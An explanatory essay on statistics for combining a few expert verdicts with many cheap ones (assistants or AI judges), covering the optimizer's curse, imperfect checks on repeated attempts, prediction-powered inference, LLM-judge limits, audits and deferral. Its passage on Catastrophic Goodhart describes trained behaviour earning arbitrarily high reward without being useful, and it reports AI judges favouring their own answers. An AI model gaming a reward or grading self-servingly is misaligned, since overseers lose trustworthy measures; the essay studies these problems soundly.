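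Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, using estimates that were right on average but had random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the three options are worth the same, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better, though less than they first reported. *Correction to* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced several figures because of a mistake in the simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, choosing the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, but that estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, not the original 0.22. At two standard deviations, the overestimate is 0.21, not 0.05.

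The winner's curse is much stronger in a pool of 1,000 essays. Suppose that a reader's raw score is the essay's true merit plus a random error. When the assistants, whose validity is 0.5, score 1,000 essays, the best raw score averages about 6.5, but the winner's true merit averages only 1.62. When the lecturer scores 10 essays, the best raw score averages 1.71 and the winner's true merit averages 1.39.

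Shrinking each raw score towards the average corrects this. The score's distance from the average is multiplied by the square of the reader's validity, and that square is 0.25 for the assistants and 0.81 for the lecturer. Smith and Winkler proposed a general version, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* also recommends. It combines each estimate with the value expected beforehand and ranks the options by the result.

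If the same assistants scored every essay equally carefully, shrinking the scores doesn't change their order, so the same student wins. Shrinking can change the winner when different readers scored different essays. For example, an assistant's raw score of 4 shrinks to 1.0 and the lecturer's 1.5 shrinks to 1.2, so the essay with the lower raw score is the better choice. Shrinking also matters when the department can decline to award the prize. A winner's raw score of 6.5 shrinks to a merit of 1.62, which is roughly the top 5% of an ordinary year, whereas the raw score taken at face value would make the student the best in the university's history.

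### When a few errors are enormous

When errors are normally distributed, a wider search still finds better cases, even though they tend to fall short of their estimates. But if errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution, a wide enough search can pick the cases with the largest errors instead of the best cases.

Suppose a marking program has a validity of 0.9 on ordinary essays, but one essay in 100 contains odd formatting that adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points, unrelated to merit. An essay with the bonus will almost certainly beat every essay without one. Among 10 essays, there is a 90% chance that none has the bonus, and the winner's expected merit is about 1.25. With 25 essays, expected merit rises to nearly 1.4. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one essay has the bonus, and expected merit falls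 to about 0.8. With 1,000, the winner will almost certainly be an essay with a large bonus, and its expected merit is no higher than that of an essay picked at random.

An audit of 10 random essays would miss the problem nine times in ten. Having the lecturer read a shortlist reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. In a pile of 10,000, about 100 essays would have the bonus, and they would fill all ten places on the shortlist. She would then be choosing from ten essays of random merit, and her result would fall back to 1.39, the same as without the program. Capping scores, or checking why the top essays scored so highly, would help more than enlarging the pile.

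Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a related result about training language models. Developers often train a model to get high scores from a second model, the reward model, which has learned to imitate people's preferences. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. If those errors are light-tailed, the best-scoring behaviour can become arbitrarily useful as developers relax the penalty. If they are heavy-tailed, some behaviour gets an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty but is no more useful than the original model's.

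The errors that Kwa and colleagues measured in existing reward models looked light-tailed, so the proof describes a possible failure rather than an observed one. They expect that future reward sources may have heavier-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in practice. An organisation that uses any automatic score for selection should probably worry more about rare, large errors than about average accuracy, because a wide search is so good at finding such errors.

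### Repeated attempts with an imperfect check

An organisation can also enlarge the pool by generating more candidates. A cheap AI model can write a hundred solutions to one programming problem, and an automatic check can accept or reject each one. If the check were perfect, even a weak model would succeed given enough attempts.

Real checks accept some wrong solutions. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling FLaws*, used two sets of short programming problems, each with a basic set of tests and a much more thorough one. The models made repeated attempts until a solution passed the basic tests, and the thorough tests then showed whether it was correct. A solution that passed the basic tests was more likely to be wrong if it came from a weaker model. For many of the weaker models, accepted solutions were correct less often than a single, unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, a much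 stronger model. More attempts can't close this gap, because they don't make the check stricter.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are best if a wrong solution does harm and submitting nothing is neutral. They collected 200 attempts per problem and calculated the average reward for every possible limit on attempts. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models they highlight, even though making more attempts carried no penalty of its own.

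They explained the low limits with a simple model, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. In the simple model, 58% of the problems are easy, and each attempt at them has an 87% chance of being correct. The rest are hard, and the chance is 13%. The check accepts every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following chances for each attempt.

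| Attempt | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| Second, if the first failed the check | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| Third, if both failed the check | 15% | 21% | 42% |

Most easy problems leave the pool after one attempt, so later attempts are mainly at hard problems, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. Another attempt is worth making only if the chance that an accepted solution is right exceeds loss / (benefit + loss), where the loss is from a wrong solution and the benefit is from a right one. If the loss equals the benefit, this threshold is 50%, so two attempts are best. If the loss is 0.7 times the benefit, the threshold is 41%, which just allows a third attempt. If the loss is ten times the benefit, the threshold is 91%, and even the first attempt isn't worth making. In the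 fitted model, the best number of attempts was three or fewer for Llama 3.1 8B, and when the loss was ten times the benefit, it was zero for almost all the models.

The experiment's results varied by model. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the share of wrong solutions rose only slowly with further attempts, and the best number of attempts was much higher, especially when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference. The models are old and the problems were short exercises, so the numbers are a poor guide to how many attempts a current model should make, but the limit that a faulty check imposes doesn't depend on the model's age.

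Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, an October preprint from Microsoft Research India, turns that limit into an exact formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the chance that the check accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then a = t × p is the chance of a right, accepted answer, and s = a + f × (1 − p) is the chance of any accepted answer. If the attempts at a problem are independent and the system submits one accepted answer at random,

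chance of submitting a right answer after N attempts = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right. The second is the chance that the check accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate can approach the first factor but never exceed it. On the hard problems above, that limit is 0.13/0.3475, or 37%. After ten attempts, there is a 75% chance that at least one answer is right, but the system submits a right one only 37% of the time.

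The gap is just as wide in measured data. On a set of 128 competition-style mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually solved 98% at least once, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. The problems also differ greatly in difficulty. Averaged across the problems, 27% of the model's attempts succeed, which would give it a 96% chance of at least one success in ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

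Adding a second model helps less than its separate accuracy suggests, since models tend to fail on the same problems. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had failed independently, the gain would have been 5 percentage points, but it was only 1.6. Extra checks can also add little. On another mathematics set, at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, and taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of relying on one changed almost nothing. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, using nine verdicts brought a gain of as much as 4.8 points.

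Iyengar also found that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass a fixed set of tests, with the share that passed ranging from 1.5% for a weak model to 31% for GPT-4o. Weaker models' accepted solutions can still be wrong more often, as found earlier, because weaker models produce more wrong answers. Suppose a strong model gets 90 of 100 attempts right, and 31% of its 10 wrong answers pass. About 3% of its accepted answers are then wrong. If a weak model gets 10 right, and 1.5% of its 90 wrong answers pass, about 12% of its accepted answers are wrong. Because the share of wrong answers that pass depends on the model, an organisation should measure it again whenever it changes the model.

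The finding that a few attempts can be best still applies when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as with a bug that opens a security hole. The newer paper doesn't overturn this finding, because it counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. On that assumption, another attempt never lowers the expected result, though it stops helping once success nears the ceiling.

Iyengar proposes using a small pilot with known answers, typically 8 to 64 attempts at each problem, to choose the number of attempts, the models and the strictness of the check. Plans made this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. On a set of real software repairs, for instance, adding an AI check to a single attempt lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected correct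 repairs and there was no other attempt to use instead. With four or more attempts, a strict check was the better choice.

The pilot has to resemble the cases and models that come later. When Iyengar used only the oldest of 175 software-repair systems as a small pilot, every forecasting method badly underestimated how many problems the newer systems would solve.

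## Estimating an average from a few expert verdicts and many cheap ones

Suppose the dean wants to know only what share of the university's 20,000 essays have a serious flaw. Assistants with the same error rates as before skim all of them. If 5% are flawed, the assistants flag 800 of the 1,000 flawed essays and 3,800 of the 19,000 sound ones, so they report that 23% of essays have a serious flaw.

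Skimming more essays won't bring the flagged share closer to the true 5%. With 1,000 essays, it would usually fall within 2.6 percentage points of 23%, and with 20,000, within 0.6 points. The dean's estimate would look precise but be 18 points too high, because false alarms add 19 points and misses subtract only 1.

Adding the same error to every verdict matters far more when estimating an average than when choosing a winner. An assistant who adds five marks to every essay still picks the right prizewinner, but she raises the average by five marks.

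### Subtracting the average error

If the lecturer judges a random sample of the essays, the dean can measure the assistants' average error and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its current name, but survey statisticians had long used its simplest version, the difference estimator.

Suppose the dean wants the average mark. The assistants' marks for the whole pile average 66.0. The lecturer marks 100 essays drawn at random and gives them an average of 60.5, while the assistants had given the same 100 an average of 64.8. The assistants were therefore 4.3 marks too generous on average, and the corrected figure is 66.0 − 4.3 = 61.7. In general,

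corrected average = average cheap verdict on the pile − average of (cheap verdict − expert verdict) on the audit sample,

where a cheap verdict is one from the approximation.

The lecturer's own average of 60.5 is also an unbiased estimate, but 61.7 is better because it adjusts for which essays were drawn. The assistants gave the sampled essays 1.2 marks less on average than the whole pile, which suggests that the sample was slightly weak. The method therefore adds 1.2 marks to the lecturer's average. The assistants' generosity doesn't affect this correction, because it raises their marks equally on the sample and on the pile.

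The precision of the corrected average depends on how much the assistants' errors vary:

variance = variance of the cheap verdicts' errors / n + variance of the cheap verdicts / N,

where n is the number of cases the expert judges and N is the number with only a cheap verdict. Suppose both sets of marks have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.9. The errors then have a variance of 100 + 100 − 180 = 20, and the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.45, compared with 1.0 for the lecturer's average alone. The dean can report 61.7 ± 0.9 instead of 60.5 ± 2.0. To match that without the assistants, the lecturer would have to mark about 490 essays.

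Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the correction to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Their confidence intervals are valid however bad the machine-learning predictions are. But the method estimates the average verdict the expert would give, so if the lecturer is too harsh, the corrected average will be too low.

The guarantee also depends on how the sample was chosen and used. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the expert's cases must be drawn at random from the same population. Otherwise, even the expert's own average will be biased.

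The approximation must also not have learned from the sampled cases. If the department adjusts an AI model's instructions until the model matches the lecturer on her 100 essays, it will make smaller errors on those essays than on the rest. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. When they tried it with house prices predicted from satellite images, the confidence intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

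### When the correction makes things worse

Subtracting the average error removes the bias, but it can give the dean a less precise estimate than the lecturer's verdicts alone. This happens with the flawed essays. If we treat the lecturer's verdicts as correct, the assistants are wrong on 20% of essays, and their errors have a variance of 0.168. Her verdicts have a variance of only 0.048, because nearly all of them are the same. With a sample of 100, the corrected share has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 2.2 for her verdicts alone. The corrected estimate is therefore only about as precise as one based on 28 of her verdicts alone.

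When the pile is much larger than the sample, a formula in Song and colleagues' paper implies that the plain correction helps only if the covariance between the cheap and expert verdicts is more than half the variance of the cheap ones. If the two sets of verdicts have equal variance, their correlation must exceed 0.5.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the cheap verdicts a weight, λ:

weighted estimate = expert average on the sample + λ × (cheap average on the pile − cheap average on the sample).

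A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the cheap verdicts. With a very large pile, the best weight is the covariance divided by the variance of the cheap verdicts, which is 0.9 for the marks and 0.16 for the flags. Suppose the lecturer finds 6 flawed essays in her 100, and the assistants flagged 25 of the same 100. The plain correction gives 6 + 23 − 25 = 4%. The weighted version gives 6 − 0.16 × 2 = 5.7%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, slightly smaller than with the lecturer's verdicts alone.

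According to *PPI++*, choosing the weight this way is essentially never worse than either extreme. In practice, the weight must also be estimated from data. Fitting it on the expert's sample introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows, while setting some of the expert's verdicts aside to fit it leaves fewer for estimating the average.

### The most that cheap verdicts can add

Even with an unlimited supply of cheap verdicts, there is a limit to how much they can add. Suppose the assistants have marked so many essays that their average over the pile is known exactly. The only uncertainty left comes from the lecturer's sample, and the variance of the weighted estimate is

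(variance of expert verdicts − 2λ × covariance + λ² × variance of cheap verdicts) / n.

With the best weight, this becomes

variance of expert verdicts × (1 − ρ²) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the cheap and the expert verdicts. Without any cheap verdicts, m expert verdicts would give a variance of (variance of expert verdicts) / m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 − ρ²).

So n expert verdicts combined with unlimited cheap ones are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) expert verdicts alone. The table shows what 100 expert verdicts are worth as the number of other cases with a cheap verdict grows.

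| Correlation | 100 other cases | 1,000 other cases | 10,000 other cases | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 132 | 180 | 194 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 168 | 379 | 505 | 526 |

When the correlation between cheap and expert verdicts is 0.5, cheap verdicts beyond the first thousand or so add almost nothing. At 0.7, going from 1,000 cheap verdicts to 10,000 adds the equivalent of 14 expert verdicts, while raising the correlation to 0.8 with the same 1,000 adds about 59. The assistants who flag flawed essays agree with the lecturer 80% of the time, but the correlation between their verdicts and hers is only 0.31. At that correlation, however many essays they skim, adding their verdicts to her 100 gives an estimate at most as precise as 111 of her verdicts would give alone.

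If the lecturer had more hours to sell, human assistants would rarely be worth hiring for this at the earlier prices of £5 for a skim and £20 for one of her readings. Skimming the 100 essays in the sample and 1,000 others costs £5,500. At a correlation of 0.5, that improves the estimate by the same amount as 29 more of her readings, which would cost about £590. At 0.9, it is equivalent to 279 more readings, which would cost almost the same as the skims. The method makes more sense with an AI model that costs pennies per essay. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a model whose squared correlation with human raters is below 0.2. At 0.2, the model can add the equivalent of at most 25 human verdicts to a sample of 100.

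Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts can beat the best weighted estimate, so the limit applies to all such methods. A method that also used the content of the cases might do better.

### Judges that are no better than the model they evaluate

AI developers often use one language model, called the judge, to grade another model's answers. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that such judges tend to favour their own answers, longer answers and answers that contain lists. Correcting the average with some expert verdicts removes the resulting bias, so the remaining question is how many fewer expert verdicts are needed when a judge is used.

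A judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of expert verdicts needed for a given precision. In the theorem, experts mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and the model's score is the share they mark right. The judge marks the answers too, and its agreement is the share on which it matches the experts. If the agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score, the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the experts' can't exceed 0.5. Combining a hundred expert verdicts with the judge's marks then gives an estimate no more precise than 200 expert verdicts would give alone, however many answers the judge marks.

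Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge agrees with the experts on 90% of the answers. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers for it to find. Its usefulness depends on which answers it misjudges.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Score the judge gives (true score 90%) | Most that 100 expert verdicts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 right answers | 80% | 180 |
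| Rejects 50 right answers and accepts 50 wrong ones | 90% | 125 |
| Accepts all 100 wrong answers | 100% | 100 |

Even in the best case, half of the judge's rejections are mistaken. The proof implies that the multiplier can't exceed twice the model's score, so it is at most 1.8 for a model that scores 90% and approaches 2 only for a nearly perfect model.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the result applies equally to crowdworkers, and it also applies to our assistants. The assistants disagree with the lecturer on 20% of essays when only 5% are flawed, so their mistakes outnumber the flawed essays. This problem is common when estimating how often something rare happens.

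The theorem assumes that the expert's cases are a simple random sample and that marking an answer is about as hard as producing one. The limit is looser when marking is much easier, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, 100 expert verdicts could be worth up to 400, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 2,000. But people most want help evaluating new models, which are often better than any available judge.

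Dorner and colleagues checked the theory on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges by treating each one's answers as the answer key. The multiplier stayed below two, often well below, except when the leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, the multiplier with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it.

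Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. The multiplier rose when Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability for each answer instead of a verdict, but it was still below two when Llama judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects didn't change much either. The multiplier didn't reach two in any subject when GPT-4 judged stronger models, and it exceeded two in only six when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

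These models are all old, and a current model would judge them much better. But the models that developers now want to evaluate have improved too. The theorem compares a judge with the model it evaluates, so the difficulty eases only if judges have improved faster than the models they evaluate.

### How an accurate judge can get the ranking wrong

An automated judge can agree with human experts on, say, 85% of cases and still rank the models it evaluates in the wrong order, because its bias may differ from one model to the next. Developers often cite such agreement rates to justify replacing the experts.

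Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the judge gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Models A and B both get the same 80 right. Of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95, because it matches the judge on the first 80 and on the 15 questions that it and the judge both get wrong. B scores 80 + 5 = 85, because it loses a point for each of the 15 questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

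Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal is complete whenever the questions have two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is. With more possible answers, two models can give different wrong answers, so the effect is weaker. When Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, judged ten leading models, their ranking still changed a great deal.

A judge that agrees with the expert on 85% of verdicts could, in the worst case, overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Its ranking of two models is therefore guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models usually differ by a few points, and ranking those reliably would take agreement above 99%.

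High agreement isn't necessary for a correct ranking, either. In another test, Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random. It still ranked the models almost perfectly, because random mistakes pull every model's score towards the middle without changing the order.

A judge can have no average bias and still be useless. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, construct a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the answers. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the judge approves a random 90% of its answers, the judge gives the correct score and agrees with the experts 82% of the time. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, and it would give the next model 90% too, regardless of that model's accuracy.

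The remedy is to correct each model's score separately. When answers are open-ended, this requires a new expert sample for every model, so comparing ten models at 100 expert verdicts each takes 1,000 in total. Reusing one model's correction for another would bring back the problem.

### Planning the number of expert reviews

The same arithmetic can tell an organisation how many expert reviews to buy. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the number of reviews a study would need if it used only human experts. An AI model then rates every case, and humans review a random subset. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

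human reviews needed = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n* / N),

where n* is the number needed without the AI model and N is now the total number of cases the model rates.

For example, suppose a study would need 200 human reviews without AI ratings, and the squared correlation between the AI and human ratings is 0.7. If the AI rates 400 cases, humans have to review 93 of them. If it rates 2,000, they have to review 65. Humans have to review at least 200 × 0.3 = 60 cases, however many the AI rates. If the squared correlation is only 0.1, a study that would need 100 human reviews without AI ratings still needs about 95 with 200 AI ratings and 92 with 400.

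Kim concludes that an organisation can use an AI model without first establishing that it agrees closely with humans, because even a moderate correlation saves some reviews. This is more encouraging than the doubling theorem might suggest. But the plan depends on a pilot study to measure the correlation, and a pilot that is too small or unrepresentative can overestimate it. Planning with a deliberately low figure is therefore safer. If the squared correlation turns out to be 0.5 instead of 0.7, 65 human reviews with 2,000 AI ratings are worth about 126 human reviews instead of the intended 200.

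Humans can also review more of the cases on which the AI model is least reliable. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In her example, the AI model rates two groups of 500 cases, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3, and the goal is again to match the precision of 200 human reviews. This takes at least 94 human reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Reviewing the same share of each group would take about 101. The saving is modest, and it reached only 12.9% in Kim's comparisons even when the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1.

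### When the cheap verdict is less detailed

A cheap verdict can also be less detailed than the expert's. Suppose the lecturer can score an essay separately on argument, evidence, structure, originality and prose, or just give it one overall mark. The department wants a formula that predicts all five scores for any new essay. It could spend some of its money on overall marks, which are cheaper.

Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, work out when this pays. They assume that the overall mark is a weighted average of the separate scores, plus noise, and that each score depends linearly on measurable features of the essay. Money moved from detailed scores to overall marks loses some information about all five scores and gains information about only one combination of them. To be worth buying, overall marks must therefore provide more than five times as much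 information per pound about that combination. In symbols, with K separate scores, the condition is

(cost × noise variance of a detailed score × sum of squared weights) / (cost × noise variance of an overall mark) > K,

where each cost is for a whole essay.

This condition is hard to meet. With five equal weights, the sum of squared weights is one fifth, so an overall mark as noisy as each separate score must cost less than a twenty-fifth as much as the detailed scores. If nearly all the weight is on argument, the overall mark must cost less than about a fifth as much, but it then carries little information about the other four scores.

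If the department doesn't know the weights, it has to learn them from the same data, which raises the threshold from K to dK / (d − K + 1), where d is the number of features. With five scores, the threshold rises from 5 to 6.25 if there are 20 features, and to 15 if there are six. In the six-feature case, an equally weighted overall mark would have to cost less than a seventy-fifth as much.

With five scores, overall marks could reduce the prediction error by at most a fifth, even if they were free and perfectly precise, because only detailed scoring can reduce the other four fifths. When the weights are unknown, overall marks can reduce the error by at most 16% with 20 features and about 7% with six.

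In simulations with 20 features and unknown weights, Xu and colleagues used a method that learned how to divide the budget as it went along. When the information ratio was 20 times the threshold, the method reduced total error over the run by 5.3% compared with buying only detailed scores. At five times the threshold, the reduction was 1.1%, which could have been chance. At or below the threshold, trying out the overall marks increased the error by about 4%. The simulations used the theory's assumptions, so they don't show how real overall marks behave, but they suggest that an organisation should expect little from cheap overall marks when it needs the details.

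### The individual verdicts stay wrong

Correcting an average doesn't make the individual cases accurate. After finding that the assistants are 4.3 marks too generous on average, the dean could take 4.3 marks off every essay to make the average about right. But a typical student's mark would still be off by about 4.5, because the assistants were much too generous to some students and too harsh to others.

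The dean might learn that about 5% of the essays in the pile have a serious flaw, but not which flagged essays are sound or which unflagged ones are flawed. To limit errors on individual essays, the assistants need to defer to the lecturer on the doubtful ones.

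## How to use the expert's remaining hours

The assistants have skimmed the whole pile, and the lecturer still has a few hours for it. She could audit a random sample of their verdicts. She could rely on *deferral*, in which the assistants pass her the cases they are unsure about. Or she could check every verdict before it takes effect, but then her hours would limit coverage again.

### How much a clean audit proves

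If the lecturer checks 100 random verdicts out of 10,000 and finds no harmful errors, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 300 harmful errors in the pile. A pile with that rate would produce a clean sample of 100 roughly one time in 20. After n clean checks, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, so lowering the bound to 10 errors in 10,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks. If she finds one harmful error in the 100, the bound rises to 4.7%.

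Whether a possible 3% error rate matters depends on how bad the errors are. If each good verdict is worth £10 and 3% of verdicts are harmful, the scheme does net harm once a harmful verdict costs more than about £320. A clean audit of 100 verdicts is reassuring if an error means a wasted weekend, but much less so if an error costs a hundred times what a good verdict is worth.

The department may instead want to know whether enough of the assistants' flags are correct to justify acting on all of them. The break-even share was 9% if a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and 23% if it does 3. The closer the true share is to break-even, the more flags the lecturer needs to check. If she checks 100 random flags and finds 17 correct, the true share is probably between 11% and 26%, which is enough to show that the assistants help if a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, but not to show whether they help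 if it does 3. If she checks 400 and finds 68 correct, the range narrows to between 14% and 21%, and she can conclude that acting on every flag would do more harm than good if a false alarm does 3 units of harm.

### Random checks or doubtful cases

Random checks keep the assistants honest for the same reason the random draw of papers kept Samantha's predictors honest. If an assistant passed 270 essays unread, a random check of 27 would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one flawed essay among them. If the lecturer read only essays marked "doubtful", the assistant could avoid detection by marking everything "certainly fine".

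Checking doubtful cases corrects far more errors than checking random ones. In the earlier example, the assistants flagged 230 of the 1,000 essays, marking 50 flags as confident (25 correct) and 180 as doubtful (15 correct). They passed the other 770 essays, 10 of which were flawed. They were therefore wrong about 200 essays, so 100 random checks would find about 20 errors, while 100 checks of doubtful flags would find about 92. But if the lecturer checked only doubtful flags, she would learn nothing about the 10 flawed essays that the assistants passed or the 25 confident flags that were wrong.

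The number of errors corrected isn't quite the right measure, because some errors matter more than others. If the lecturer's own verdict is always right, then

value of checking an essay that would otherwise pass = chance of a flaw × benefit of a rewrite

value of checking an essay that would otherwise go back = chance of no flaw × loss from a false alarm.

Suppose the department would otherwise act only on the confident flags, which was the best policy earlier. The table shows the average value of one check, assuming a benefit of 10.

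| What the lecturer checks | False alarm costs 1 | False alarm costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A confident flag (50% flawed) | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| A doubtful flag (8% flawed) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| An essay the assistants passed (1.3% flawed) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A random essay | 0.28 | 0.33 |

When a false alarm loses 1 unit, the expert should use her 100 checks on doubtful flags, which adds 83 units compared with about 28 for random checks. When it loses 3, she should start with the 50 confident flags. A check adds the most when the chance of a flaw is close to the threshold for acting, which is 9% in the first case and 23% in the second. The instruction "Send me the ones you're unsure about" is therefore slightly misleading, because people are likely to send the essays where they feel the chances are even.

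Setting aside 30 of the 100 checks for a random sample would lose about 17 units when a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. That loss seems reasonable, because the table's accuracy depends on the error rates in it, and the assistants' labels of "confident" and "doubtful" need an independent check.

The lecturer can also choose all her checks at random but with unequal chances. Suppose she reads half the doubtful flags and one in 20 of the other essays, or 131 in all. To estimate the total number of errors, she counts each error among the doubtful flags twice and each error elsewhere 20 times. If she finds 82 errors among the doubtful flags and 2 elsewhere, her estimate is 164 + 40 = 204, close to the true 200. The estimate is unbiased as long as every essay had some chance of selection, but it is rather noisy, since one more error found among the other essays would add 20 to it.

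### Deferral with a guaranteed error rate

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) uses a random sample to decide how many doubtful cases the expert must handle. A label is a verdict on one case, and it is wrong if it differs from the one the expert would have given. The user first chooses a maximum share of wrong labels, say 5%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, say 5%.

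1. An AI model labels every case and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. The expert labels a random sample.
3. For each possible cut-off score, a program uses the sample to estimate how many wrong labels would remain in the whole pile if the expert took over only the cases above that score. It uses a cautious estimate, the upper end of a confidence interval.
4. Starting from the most certain labels, the program finds the first score at which this cautious estimate exceeds 5%.
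5. The expert labels every case with that score or a higher one, and the model's labels stand for the rest.

Suppose the pile has 10,000 cases and the expert labels a random 500. Those 500 are sorted by how certain the model is of its label, from most to least, and the model's mistakes are counted down the list. The upper bound is just under 5% with 18 mistakes out of 500 and 5.2% with 19, so the cut-off falls at the nineteenth mistake. If that mistake is about 300 places down the list, the expert labels the 40% of the pile that the model is least certain about. Together with the roughly 300 sampled cases from the rest of the pile, she labels about 4,300 cases instead of 10,000.

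The method can fail only by setting its cut-off above the first score at which the remaining errors exceed 5%. It does so only if its upper bound on the errors at that one score was too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. The program doesn't need to correct for trying thousands of cut-offs, because the number of remaining errors can't fall as the cut-off rises.

The guarantee holds even when the uncertainty scores are bad, though bad scores waste the expert's time. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always wrong on one group but reports high confidence, and always right on another but reports low confidence. The expert then labels the whole second group needlessly. The random sample still reveals the confident mistakes, so the method lowers the cut-off until few of them remain. Checking only the doubtful cases would have missed these mistakes.

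In the experiments, experts had already labelled the data, so the researchers could count the remaining errors. The table shows the results with a 5% limit. GPT-4o labelled the three sets of texts and gave its own confidence, while an older image-recognition network labelled the photographs. The last column shows the error rate that the method stayed below in 95% of runs.

| Task | Errors if the model labels everything | Expert labels saved | Errors with the method |
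|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 14% | 4.1% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28% | 4.6% |
| Whether a text contains misinformation | 18.6% | 18% | 3.8% |
| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 21.7% | 60% | 4.7% |

The model for photographs made more mistakes than GPT-4o did on misinformation, but it saved more than three times as many expert labels, probably because its uncertainty scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A less accurate approximation can be more useful for deferral if its uncertainty scores better predict its mistakes.

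A fixed rule, such as asking the expert whenever the model is at least 10% unsure, gave erratic results. On global warming, that rule saved the expert 63% of the labels but left a 10% error rate. On misinformation, a stricter 5% threshold left almost no errors, far fewer than the user had allowed, but saved the expert under 3% of the labels.

Combining models helped more than adjusting one model's confidence scores. On political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. A program that learned which model to trust on each article, and how much, saved 42%. Correcting GPT-4o's confidence separately for outlets with different political leanings raised its saving only from about 14% to 17%. All these models are old, and better ones should save more.

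But the method fixes the error rate and lets the expert's workload vary, while an organisation with a scarce expert has a fixed number of her hours and has to let the error rate vary. A saving of 14% still leaves the lecturer with 86% of the pile. If she can read only a tenth of it, she can label a random sample, spend her remaining hours on the most uncertain cases, and use the sample to calculate an upper bound on the errors left in the rest. The bound may be 20% instead of 5%, in which case the department has to decide whether verdicts of that quality are worth using.

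### Learning which expert to ask

Some systems learn from past cases when to defer and to whom. The usual training method needs every expert's opinion on every training case, which can use up the time that deferral is supposed to save. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer opinions. For each training case, the program picks one expert at random and then decides, also at random, whether to ask for that expert's opinion. It discards deferral rules that perform badly as it learns, and it is more likely to ask when the remaining rules disagree strongly about the chosen expert.

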